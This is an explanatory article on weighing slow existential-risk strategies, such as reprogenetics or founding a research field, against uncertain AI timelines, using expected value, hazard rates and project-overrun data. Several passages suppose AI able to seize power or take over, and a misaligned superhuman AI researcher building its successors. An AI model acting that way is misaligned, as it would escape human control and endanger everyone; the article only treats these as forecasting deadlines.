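# Weighing slow strategies against existential risk when time may run out

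## The problem of strategies that may finish too late

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who want to reduce such risks can choose measures that work within months, or measures that take years or decades to help, such as founding a field of research. Even a well-executed slow measure won't help if the catastrophe comes first. But *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) points out that on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk is enormously valuable. A strategy with a poor chance of finishing in time may therefore still be worth considering.

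Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as TsviBT, promotes reprogenetics, which means choosing or editing the genes of embryos or of the cells they come from. He hopes it will produce many people who can solve problems that no one alive today can solve, especially how to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means AI with enough general reasoning ability to improve itself and probably take over the world soon afterwards. Funders have told him several times that they don't want to pay for reprogenetics, because AGI is coming too soon for it to matter.

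Benson-Tilsen sets out the objection more fully in a 2026 *FAQ* devoted to this question. According to the objection, AGI will probably arrive within a decade or two, when even brilliant children born today would still be at school or would barely have started work. The benefit, measured in percentage points of existential risk averted, must therefore be small, and anyone who wants to raise human intelligence should work on adults. Benson-Tilsen concedes much of this, writing that reprogenetics is almost totally useless if AGI comes within 15 years.

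As the funders state it, though, the objection is incomplete because it doesn't include a probability. Suppose reprogenetics needed exactly 20 years. A funder who thinks AGI is 90% likely within 20 years gives reprogenetics a 10% chance of arriving in time, and a funder who thinks AGI is 40% likely gives it a 60% chance. Both could say "too soon", but the second should value the work six times as highly as the first.

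The payoff is missing too. Benson-Tilsen believes that making AGI safe is too hard for people of present ability, and that greater human intelligence is one of the few ways out. If he is right, a modest chance of getting there in time is worth a lot. Somebody who expects cleverer people simply to build dangerous AI sooner will put the payoff at zero or below, and then the date of AGI hardly matters to the decision. (The *FAQ* leaves the possible harms of intelligence amplification aside, so it cannot settle this.)

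The obvious alternative use of the money is to try to raise the intelligence of adults, which avoids the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody has a method that there is good reason to expect will work, that each experiment would take months or years, and that without a very large project the research could take decades. He may be too pessimistic, but a funder who rejects one project for being slow should have at least a rough estimate of how long the alternative will take.

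### The terms and the basic rule

The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. A lottery ticket with a one in ten chance of paying £100 has an expected value of £10, even though no ticket pays £10.

A strategy's deadline is the time after which it can no longer affect the risk. Nobody knows the date, so an estimate should spread probability over many years. For AI, the deadline is usually the arrival of transformative AI, which is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance AI that could take over or double the pace of science. A person's timelines are their probabilities for when this, or some other stated AI milestone, will happen.

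A strategy's lead time is the time from its start until it begins to reduce the risk. Fast strategies have a lead time under about 5 years. Slow strategies have either a medium lead time, of roughly 5 to 15 years, or a long one, of more than 15.

The hazard rate is the probability that the deadline falls in the next year, given that it has not yet come. In one of Benson-Tilsen's illustrations, the rate is 5% every year. The chance that the deadline is still ahead is then 95% after one year, about 60% after ten and about 36% after twenty. The rate can also change over time. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective charity, describes asteroid risk as spread roughly evenly over time, while the effects of climate change are likely to be moderate in the near term and could be large much later.

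With these terms the basic rule fits on one line:

*expected value = chance of finishing in time × value if it finishes in time*

Take an invented strategy that has a 30% chance of finishing in time and would then lower existential risk by 2 percentage points:

0.30 × 2 = 0.6 percentage points

Even after lateness removes 70% of its value, the slow strategy would still do more good than a fast one that is certain to finish and lowers the risk by half a percentage point.

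The second factor has to include every way the strategy could fail other than finishing late. If the invented strategy has an even chance of working, and would lower the risk by 4 points when it works, its value if it finishes in time is 2 points. Keeping doubts about whether a strategy would work separate from doubts about whether it will finish in time helps to avoid double counting. Someone who is vaguely sceptical of a project can easily mark it down once for being implausible and again for being slow, when both reflect the same worry.

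The rule also treats a late result as worthless, which is often too harsh. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes the milder claim in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that plans that produce results after transformative AI are likely to be significantly disrupted. *Timelines to what?* (2026), by a writer using the name tlevin, goes further and rejects the idea of a single deadline, because people will make many of the decisions that shape AI's effects in the years before and after any milestone. Where late work keeps some of its value, we can correct the rule by adding a second term, the chance of finishing late multiplied by the value of a late result.

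Some strategies change the deadline they have to meet, which is harder to account for. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a credible path to smarter humans would weaken the case for building AGI, because people could hope for faster scientific progress without it. He presumes the effect is not very large. If it were, nobody could estimate the deadline and the lead time separately, and the simple multiplication would understate the strategy's value.

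### What the slow strategies are

Ord lists work that can have a large impact, but only after several years. Examples include founding a research field, organisation or movement, writing a book, doing foundational research, completing a PhD, making a major career change, rising through the ranks of a government or large organisation, and training students in AI safety. Benson-Tilsen (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, adds human intelligence enhancement, and asks AI safety researchers to stay open to ideas that may help only in twenty years. The lead times below are rough, and the one for a senior government post is only a guess based on ordinary careers.

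| Strategy | Rough lead time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a book | 5 years | Ord: planning, finding a publisher, writing, publication, then a year or more to take effect |
| Completing a PhD | 4 to 6 years | Usual length of the degree |
| Founding a research field | 10 years | Ord: AI governance grew from one scholar's proposal to hundreds of practitioners |
| Building a movement | up to 17 years | Ord: Giving What We Can, begun in 2009, now has over 10,000 members |
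| Rising to a senior government post | 10 to 20 years | Guess from ordinary careers |
| Foundational research on AI safety | 20 years | Benson-Tilsen |
| Reprogenetics | over 15 to 20 years | *FAQ*: children must grow up, after the laboratory work is complete |

Some of these figures make their strategies look faster than they are, and others make them look slower. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, did some good long before its seventeenth year, so its lead time was shorter than the table suggests. But Ord draws his examples from projects that worked, several of them his own, which leaves out the many proposed fields that never attract any practitioners.

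Reprogenetics has the longest chain of steps. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) describes them. Researchers must know which genes are associated with high intelligence, and Benson-Tilsen thinks they already know enough. They must produce a cell with the chosen genes, which he expects to be feasible. They must then bring that cell into the right epigenomic state, the pattern of chemical marks that switches genes on and off and lets an embryo develop healthily. Nobody can do this yet, and he calls it the main bottleneck. The wait of 15 or 20 years begins only after all these steps are complete.

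Benson-Tilsen's 2023 post also proposes that some people develop an empathy so exact that they could tell an AI developer "if you succeed, everyone will die" and have the developer really take it in. It is hard to predict when anyone would have this skill. He points to therapists and a few other groups who practise something related, but doesn't estimate how long the full skill would take to develop.

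### Why this is not time preference

Economists also discount later benefits for reasons unrelated to deadlines. Money in hand can earn interest, so a pound today is worth more than a pound promised for 2046. Pure time preference, a stronger and more controversial idea, counts a person's welfare for less merely because it comes later. *The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 essay, shows how large this effect becomes over long periods. At 1% a year, the welfare of a million people living 1,500 years from now counts for less than a third of the welfare of one person alive today.

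The discount for lateness reflects only the chance that a strategy won't be ready in time to save lives. It doesn't treat a life saved in 2050 as worth less than a life saved tomorrow.

The two discounts are easy to confuse because they can produce the same number. With a constant hazard rate of 3% a year, a strategy with a lead time of 20 years has a 54% chance of finishing in time. A person who counts each successive year's welfare for 3% less will also value its result at 54% of the full amount. The discounts differ if the date of the danger is known. If everyone learned that it would arrive in exactly 50 years, the discount for lateness would vanish, but pure time preference would still reduce the result's value to 54%. If the danger were due in 15 years, the strategy would be worthless, but discounting for time preference alone would still leave it with 54% of its value.

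A more closely related concept is the catastrophe rate, the yearly probability that some catastrophe ends the future. According to *The discount rate is not zero*, Ord accepts this in *The Precipice* as the only proper reason to discount future lives. A strategy aimed at one risk can become useless if a different catastrophe happens first. If someone spends 30 years building defences against asteroids, an asteroid could hit before the defences are ready, but AI or a pandemic could also kill everyone before then.

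### How the discussion developed

The published discussion goes back at least to 2014, when Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that the value of work on these risks depends heavily on when people do it. Because distant dangers are hard to make out, early research on a specific threat may miss its target, so he preferred to spend the early years choosing a direction, gaining skills and recruiting others. He assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years off. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the date is uncertain, that a catastrophe or some other unforeseen event may ruin long preparations, and that only people working now can do anything about dangers that come early. Benson-Tilsen calculated in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) how much existential risk falls when a long plan starts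 some years earlier. In 2023 he warned that a shared belief in early AGI, even a correct one, would leave slow projects short of money, since each funder would pay for the top few items on the same list. In January 2026 the research organisation Forethought published *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, which disputes the common view that effort does most good if AI comes early. In March Ord argued that people working on AI underrate projects that need five years or more, using a book as his test case. Benson-Tilsen took up the funders' objection in the *FAQ* and in *New cause area*, where he added that even a successful pause in AI development must be followed by some longer-term way out. In June tlevin, relying partly on arguments from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, answered that extra effort probably counts for most when AI comes early, and that this could tip the balance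 against even a two-year degree.

Ord and tlevin agree that the date is uncertain and that a slow project deserves some discount. They part over what to multiply by afterwards. That correction needs three more terms. A scenario is a possible course of events identified by when the deadline falls, such as "before 2029". Leverage is how much good a unit of effort does in a given scenario, leaving aside how likely the scenario is. Neglectedness is how little other work a problem will receive before the deadline, and it is one of the main things that raise leverage. Someone deciding whether to back a slow strategy can then proceed in this order:

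1. Estimate the deadline, as probabilities spread over years.
2. Estimate the strategy's lead time in the same way.
3. Work out the chance that the lead time ends before the deadline, and multiply it by the value of finishing in time.
4. Compare the result with what a faster strategy would achieve for the same money or years of work.
5. Adjust both for leverage, looking at how much other work each scenario will receive and how much is at stake in it.
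6. Decide when to start, whether the effort would do more good by delaying the deadline, and how to divide what remains between fast and slow strategies.

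## Estimating when time runs out

### Choosing the event that counts as the deadline

The deadline for a strategy depends on what the strategy would change, so different strategies could have deadlines years apart. Research on how to give AI systems safe goals has to be ready before a developer trains the system whose goals matter most. A treaty has to be in force while governments can still stop AI companies. Cleverer children can help only if people still have some influence over AI when those children grow up.

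Most published forecasts estimate when AI will reach some milestone, such as being able to do 99% of remote jobs or run AI research without people, rather than when time will run out. Anyone who uses such a date as a deadline in a plan is assuming that the two coincide.

Ord tries to forecast the deadline directly. He puts it at the arrival of transformative AI, which in *Broad Timelines* includes AI that could take over, AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress, and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. A commenter under the essay objected that these examples differ a good deal and that each is vague. People could argue for years about whether an AI is able to take over, much as they have argued about whether AGI already exists, and it is hard to tell whether someone is permanently unemployable or just unemployed. The commenter wanted milestones that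 people could measure without controversy.

Ord replied that he knew of no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know by when people must have either solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, or paused AI development. To get that date from a forecast about remote jobs, someone must also estimate the time between the automation of those jobs and the deadline. The forecast also depends on the last 1% of jobs. Some of those may stay with humans because the law requires a responsible person or because clients want a personal relationship, and neither reason affects whether AI could take over.

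For planning, Ord's argument is stronger, but the commenter's preference has some merit. Nobody can score a forecast of a vague event, and without scores it is hard to learn which forecasters to trust. A planner can get some of both advantages by forecasting a measurable milestone and then adding an explicit guess about the gap. Suppose someone expects AI to take over all AI research in 2030, and expects AI capable of seizing power to follow within three years. Their deadline then falls between 2030 and 2033, and if AI research turns out to be harder to automate than they thought, they know to revise the first part of the estimate. The gap can also be negative, since AI might become able to seize power while human lawyers and therapists are still at work.

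The deadline for alignment research may come earlier than Ord's definition suggests. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They warn that companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its own successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. If they are right, alignment work finished after the system begins designing its successors is already late, even if no AI could yet seize power.

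### Why a single date is not enough

People usually sum up their timelines with a median, the date by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened. Ord shows what this leaves out using a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Kokotajlo has since revised his views, but the example still works. As Ord reported in March 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, yet he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

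Consider a project that would be ready in January 2033. Going by the median alone, it finishes about three years too late and deserves no money. But Ord also divided Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term:

| When the AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

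The project is in time if the AI arrives in either of the last two periods, which has a 37% probability. Suppose another forecaster also has a median of 2030 but is certain that the AI will arrive between 2028 and 2032. By that forecast, the project has no chance of being in time. The second forecaster should therefore drop the project, even though the first, with the same median, should still take it seriously.

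If the probability is spread evenly within each term, Kokotajlo's figures in the table imply a hazard rate of about 11% a year until January 2029, about 15% during the next term and about 10% during the one after. The rate eventually falls because if AI still hasn't matched experts by 2033, after so much money and effort, it probably faces an unforeseen obstacle.

Ord's own distribution has a similar shape but is wider. In March he gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away, and about a one in five chance that it would arrive within five years. These figures imply a hazard rate of a little over 4% a year for the first five years, between 6% and 7% a year from then until 2038, and less than 2% a year on average over the rest of the century and beyond. Using a constant rate would therefore overstate the danger to projects that take fifty years.

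Single dates also cause trouble in public discussion. Ord expects many people to treat *AI 2027* as a failed prediction if 2027 passes uneventfully, although it was meant as one plausible early scenario. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's median estimate had been 2027 some years earlier but had moved later by the time the scenario was nearly finished.

### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord argues from disagreement among experts that nearly everyone should have a broad distribution, whatever its centre. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought that AI resembling a nation of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both are well informed. Someone who settles on a narrow range of years near either date has to think it very unlikely that equally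 capable people who disagree are seeing things more clearly, but Ord reckons that this happens about half the time. The experts also come from different fields and bring different evidence, and no single person is well placed to judge all of it.

Ord also argues that many of the experts are themselves unsure. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. Ord also cites a set of leading forecasts that Epoch AI collected in 2023, all with 80% intervals at least 50 years wide.

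He suggests that averaging the three experts' distributions is a reasonable approach. A planner would take the mean of their probabilities for each period. If one expert gives an 80% chance of arrival before 2031 and another gives 20%, their average is 50%. The averaged distribution is usually broader than a typical expert's own, because it includes each expert's uncertainty as well as the disagreement between them.

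However, averaging forecasts can overstate the uncertainty. Amodei and Erdil were forecasting different events, and Ord says a good deal of the apparent disagreement comes from people describing different aspects of the same thing. If AI research is automated in 2029 and remote work in 2035, two forecasters could both be right, and averaging their distributions would add uncertainty that neither of them has. The forecasts from 2023 are also out of date, since the forecasters hadn't seen the next three years of progress.

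In a comment replying to Ord, Greenblatt gave perhaps a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated in under two and a half years, and 50% in under five. (He uses separate percentages for how much each period should count in decisions.) He wrote that deferring to other experts doesn't move him much towards later dates. It makes his distribution a bit wider and his median correspondingly later, but it also raises his probability of very early arrival, because some of the people he respects expect AI sooner than he does. In public he states figures close to his independent view, because if everyone published an estimate that already included everyone else's, the same few opinions would be counted many times.

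Ord and Greenblatt disagree less than they appear to in their exchange. Greenblatt accepts that the distribution should be wide. His median of about 2031 is earlier than Ord's of 2038 partly because his is for automated AI research, which would probably come before transformative AI, the subject of Ord's estimate. They still disagree about whose opinion to count. Ord's argument is strongest if experts who expect long timelines are as reliable as those who expect short ones, and both groups' past forecasts can help test this.

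Ord also warns that officials who hear that experts disagree may feel free to plan around whichever date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, since they will probably agree only when the AI has nearly arrived, leaving time for little except hasty reactions.

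### The forecasts at the end of 2026

In July, Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his median was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. Erdil's median is later, at 2045, but it is for the full automation of remote work.

Forecasts of automated AI research are much earlier. In April, Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to nearly 30%. Anthropic's Jack Clark put it at 60% or more, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026), a newsletter item based on an Axios report. Clark works for a company that is trying to build such systems, so he knows more than most outsiders but also has more reason to be optimistic.

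| Forecaster | Event | When forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, speaking to Wiblin | Transformative AI | July 2026 | Median 2038 |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research and development | April 2026 | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Clark, in X-Risk Daily | The same | May 2026 | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows down |

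Only the last of these forecasts takes account of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to the company. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

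METR's estimate surprised Kokotajlo's group. In August his computer model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance, and he had thought a superhuman AI researcher 50% likely before 2029. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* reports that in November everyone in the group expected one in 2027. They had tried several methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that AI company staff report for themselves gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

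The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check much of that data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could appear later.

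A planner also has to remove the condition from the November forecast. Its authors assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, while a strategy's deadline depends on what really happens. Take the middle of their range, 50% before 2028, and suppose there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to push the event past 2027. The unconditional chance is then:

0.70 × 50% = 35%

Ord's figures from March imply only about a 6% chance of transformative AI before 2028. Someone who trusted both estimates equally, and was willing to treat the two events as one, would put the chance at roughly 20%. That is a serious chance that even a fast strategy started today will be too late, but it leaves an 80% chance that the deadline will still be ahead when 2028 begins.

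### What past errors should do to an estimate

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), who writes about AI and careers, compared a year and a half of forecasts with what followed. Superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated its pace. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. What they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

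Some of the misses were large. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had reached 94%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

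Other forecasts were accurate or overestimated the pace of progress. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. Their scenario, the best-known short-timelines forecast, was therefore too fast, but it was still closer to what happened than most forecasts.

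Individual forecasters have also changed direction. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote in August 2025 that full automation of AI research within three years was about half as likely as he had thought in January. Eight months later, he sharply shortened his timelines. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that can replace all of a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter.

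If people can predict that they will have earlier timelines next year, they should adopt the earlier timelines now, because their current estimate leaves out something they already know. Repeatedly underestimating AI progress is therefore a reason to expect AI sooner. But many of the underestimates had one cause. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. A dozen missed benchmarks that all follow from that one surprise are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent mistakes. Todd had corrected for it by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate, so a planner who shifted the corrected forecasts by the full size of the old error would be counting that error twice.

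A more careful use of the record is to change how much weight each forecaster gets. Go back to the planner who trusted Ord and the November forecasters equally and arrived at about 20% for arrival before 2028. Suppose this planner decides that the events of the past 18 months were three times as likely if people with short timelines understand AI better. The weights become 75% and 25%:

0.75 × 35% + 0.25 × 6% ≈ 28%

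The estimate rises by about eight percentage points, which is a real change but hardly a reason to abandon every project that takes more than two years. By the same reasoning, Erdil's median of 2045 deserves less weight than when he gave it. It still deserves some, because he was forecasting the full automation of remote work, and slow change in the wider economy is what forecasters have so far predicted correctly.

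The errors should also widen the distribution. When an event happens that had less than a 4% probability under a model, the model is probably wrong in some way its makers don't yet understand, and the mistake could affect later predictions in either direction. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion.

### When influence fades gradually

All of these forecasts give a date, but a strategy may lose its usefulness over several years. Ord gave Wiblin one reason to expect this. He suggested that a superintelligent system that had just finished training would resemble an extremely bright new graduate. It could be the best entry-level employee in any field and still lack the experience to run Apple. He guessed that it would need another six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. Many copies could shorten the delay by pooling what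 they learned, but they couldn't learn from events that hadn't happened yet.

Some strategies would still work during such a delay. A trained official could write rules for the use of AI in hospitals, and a book could influence how people share the new wealth. But research on aligning the first superintelligence would be of little use by then, since a misaligned system might not need experience running a company to do enormous damage. Two strategies can therefore have very different deadlines under the same forecast.

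The extra term for late results then needs an estimate of how much value would be left at various times. Imagine a project that keeps all its value if it is ready before transformative AI, half if it is ready in the three years afterwards, and none after that. If the chances of those three outcomes are 50%, 20% and 30%, the expected share is:

(0.50 × 1) + (0.20 × 0.5) + (0.30 × 0) = 0.60

A sharp deadline would have given 0.50. Influence can also decline before transformative AI arrives, as companies settle on designs and governments commit themselves to policies. If, for this reason, the project would have only 80% of its value even when it was ready before the AI arrived, the expected share falls back to 0.50. Correcting only for the useful years after the AI arrives will make slow strategies look better than they are.

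### Other catastrophes

Every other catastrophe that could end a project before it helps adds to the hazard rate. The chance that the deadline is still ahead is the chance of escaping every one of these dangers, which means multiplying the separate chances if the dangers are independent. With invented rates of 6% a year for AI and 0.2% a year for everything else, the chance of getting through 20 years is:

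0.94²⁰ × 0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.29 × 0.96 ≈ 0.28

The other dangers barely matter here, because AI accounts for nearly all of the hazard. They would matter much more if a treaty cut the yearly rate for AI to 0.1%. The chance of reaching the twentieth year would then be about 94%, and the other dangers would account for about two thirds of the remaining hazard.

The multiplication works only for catastrophes that would end the project for good. A war that destroyed advanced computer chip factories might delay AI by ten years and a breeding or research programme by five, leaving the slow strategy with more time than before.

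## Estimating the lead time and the chance of finishing in time

### Adding up the stages

Most slow strategies have stages, some of which can't begin until others have ended. The simplest way to estimate the lead time is to estimate how long each stage will take and add up the ones that must happen in sequence.

If the laboratory work for reprogenetics takes 10 years and the first children then take 18 years to grow up, the lead time is 28 years. Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up. Regulators can consider the procedure during the laboratory work, so they add to the total only if they take more than 10 years.

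A planner who adds up the typical durations of the stages instead of the averages will underestimate the total. A research stage often takes about a year but occasionally takes six, which makes the average longer than the median. Benson-Tilsen's 2022 model, in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, has ten research stages in a row, each with an average of two years and a median of only about 1.4. Adding up the ten medians gives 14 years, but the average total is 20 years and the median total is about 19, because a few of the ten stages will almost always take much longer than the median.

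Estimates can also be misleading when stages run in parallel. If a strategy needs results from two independent teams, and each has an even chance of finishing within three years, the chance that both will finish by then is only one in four.

### How much to add for delays

People are also too optimistic about their own plans. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives the usual explanation, which is that planners think through the steps of their own project and neglect how long similar projects took. It retells the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's story about a team planning a curriculum. When someone asked the team's expert how long comparable teams had needed, he said that some had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The remedy, called reference class forecasting, is to collect the results of similar projects and base the estimate on them.

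*How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) compares how long space missions were planned to take with how long they took. NASA's 122 missions took 57% longer than planned on average, with a median overrun of 35%, and nine in ten were late. SpaceX was about equally optimistic, as all 15 of its projects were late, by 40% on average. It still delivered sooner, typically promising three years and taking four, while NASA promised about four and took six or seven. Ansar and Flyvbjerg attribute this to SpaceX repeatedly building and improving the same things, while NASA tended to design each mission afresh. Someone founding a research field is closer to NASA's position.

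Energy projects have a similar record. Benjamin Sovacool and Hanee Ryu of Boston University studied 662 of them in 83 countries, according to Power Magazine, and the university reports that the average project took almost two years longer than planned. Some delays are much longer. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) found that one in five nuclear projects took more than twice as long as planned. For software, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) cites an earlier finding that schedule overruns follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of very late projects.

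*"I'll Finish It This Week" And Other Lies* (Brauer, 2021) has data on research tasks, though from only eight people, all physics researchers and students, including Brauer. They recorded 559 tasks that they meant to finish within a week. They finished 53% of them in the planned week, and the tasks took 1.7 times as many hours as expected on average. They did worst on coding and writing. The postdocs predicted their own speed little better than the undergraduates did.

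It isn't clear how to apply these figures to a plan that lasts decades. An overrun of 57%, as at NASA, would turn a 20-year plan into a 31-year one, but an overrun of two years, as in the energy projects, would turn it into a 22-year one. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) points out that reference class forecasting normally assumes that delays grow in proportion to the planned duration, and its author knows of no argument that justifies this. A planner without data on 20-year projects should try both a proportional and a fixed correction and see whether the decision changes.

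The correction should apply only to stages that can run late. Laboratory work planned for 10 years might take 57% longer, or nearly 16 years, but the time a child takes to grow up doesn't change. The corrected lead time for reprogenetics is therefore about 34 years, rather than the 44 years that would result from extending the whole plan by 57%.

Other stages have fixed dates, so a short delay can become a long one. If a policy needs a new US president to adopt it, a proposal that misses January 2029 by a few months may have to wait until January 2033.

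Some of the worst delays come from relying on technology that doesn't work yet. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the average time for a major weapon programme to deliver a capability has risen to over 12 years. The Pentagon's faster route is meant to take five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies. GAO also found programmes that had postponed intermediate milestones without moving their delivery dates. A planner for reprogenetics could make the same mistake. Nobody can yet put a cell into the right epigenomic state, so that stage needs its own wide estimate. If it slips by three years, so does the date by which the children will have grown up.

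People who start something new may object that no reference class fits them. Alexander Budzier, who studies large projects at Oxford, says in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) that the biggest warning sign of a cost blowout is people calling their project unique, because they then stop learning from history. Only 8% of the projects he studied met both budget and schedule. A new research field may be unique as a whole, but its stages usually aren't. Many people have hired researchers, won grants and persuaded a university to open a department, and they can say how long it took.

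Finally, some projects never finish. When Brauer's study ended, 17% of the tasks still had no completion date. A planner can include this possibility as a lead time of "never" or reduce the strategy's value to reflect the chance that it fails, but shouldn't do both.

### Which stages AI shortens

Past durations are a poor guide to stages where AI now does the work, most clearly mathematical proof and coding. A research plan drawn up in 2024 that allowed five years for proving a theorem needs a new estimate, because AI has since solved many open problems. In coding, Greenblatt reported in April 2026 that AI could often complete massive software tasks if the results were easy to verify. Ease of verification also affects how much time AI can save in other stages. A computer can check a proof or run a program at once, so an AI can try thousands of approaches in a day, but it saves much less time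 when each attempt takes a year to test.

Experiments on adult intelligence are of this slower kind. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen describes trying a method on one volunteer, waiting a year and getting a single data point. Even that result might mislead, because people get better at intelligence tests with practice and may need years to develop the ways of thinking that a treatment makes possible. Animal experiments help little because nobody has a good measure of animal intelligence that carries over to humans. The stem cell research behind reprogenetics gives faster feedback, and researchers can do most of the testing in animals. AI could therefore speed up the laboratory stage of reprogenetics more than it speeds up adult enhancement. However, Benson-Tilsen expects AI to help little with the most important kinds of research, because coding was never their main constraint.

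When a stage depends on an organisation, AI will probably speed it up less than it speeds up each person's work. According to the Project Management Institute, generative AI raises individual productivity by roughly 40% but the productivity of whole companies by only about 5%. A ten-year stage would take just over seven years with a 40% speedup and about nine and a half with a 5% speedup. A speedup nearer 5% is the better starting point for estimating how long a ministry will need to set up an AI regulator.

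AI hardly shortens some stages. It can draft a treaty in minutes, but governments still have to agree to it and ratify it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force because some of the required states have not ratified it. Elections follow the calendar or the constitution. Children would still have to grow up, so even if AI finished all the laboratory work for reprogenetics tomorrow, the lead time would fall only from 28 years to 18.

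### The chance of finishing in time

Once we have probabilities for the lead time and for the deadline, we can combine them. Take each possible lead time in turn. Multiply its probability by the probability that the deadline will still be ahead when that much time has passed, and then add up the results:

*chance of finishing in time = sum over t of P(lead time is t) × P(deadline falls after s + t)*

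Here *s* is the date the strategy starts. The formula assumes that the lead time and the deadline are independent, so knowing one would not help us predict the other.

Imagine a project that starts today, with a hazard rate of 5% a year:

| Lead time | Probability | Chance that the deadline is still ahead | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30% | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 8 years | 40% | 0.66 | 0.27 |
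| 15 years | 20% | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Never finishes | 10% | – | 0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.59** |

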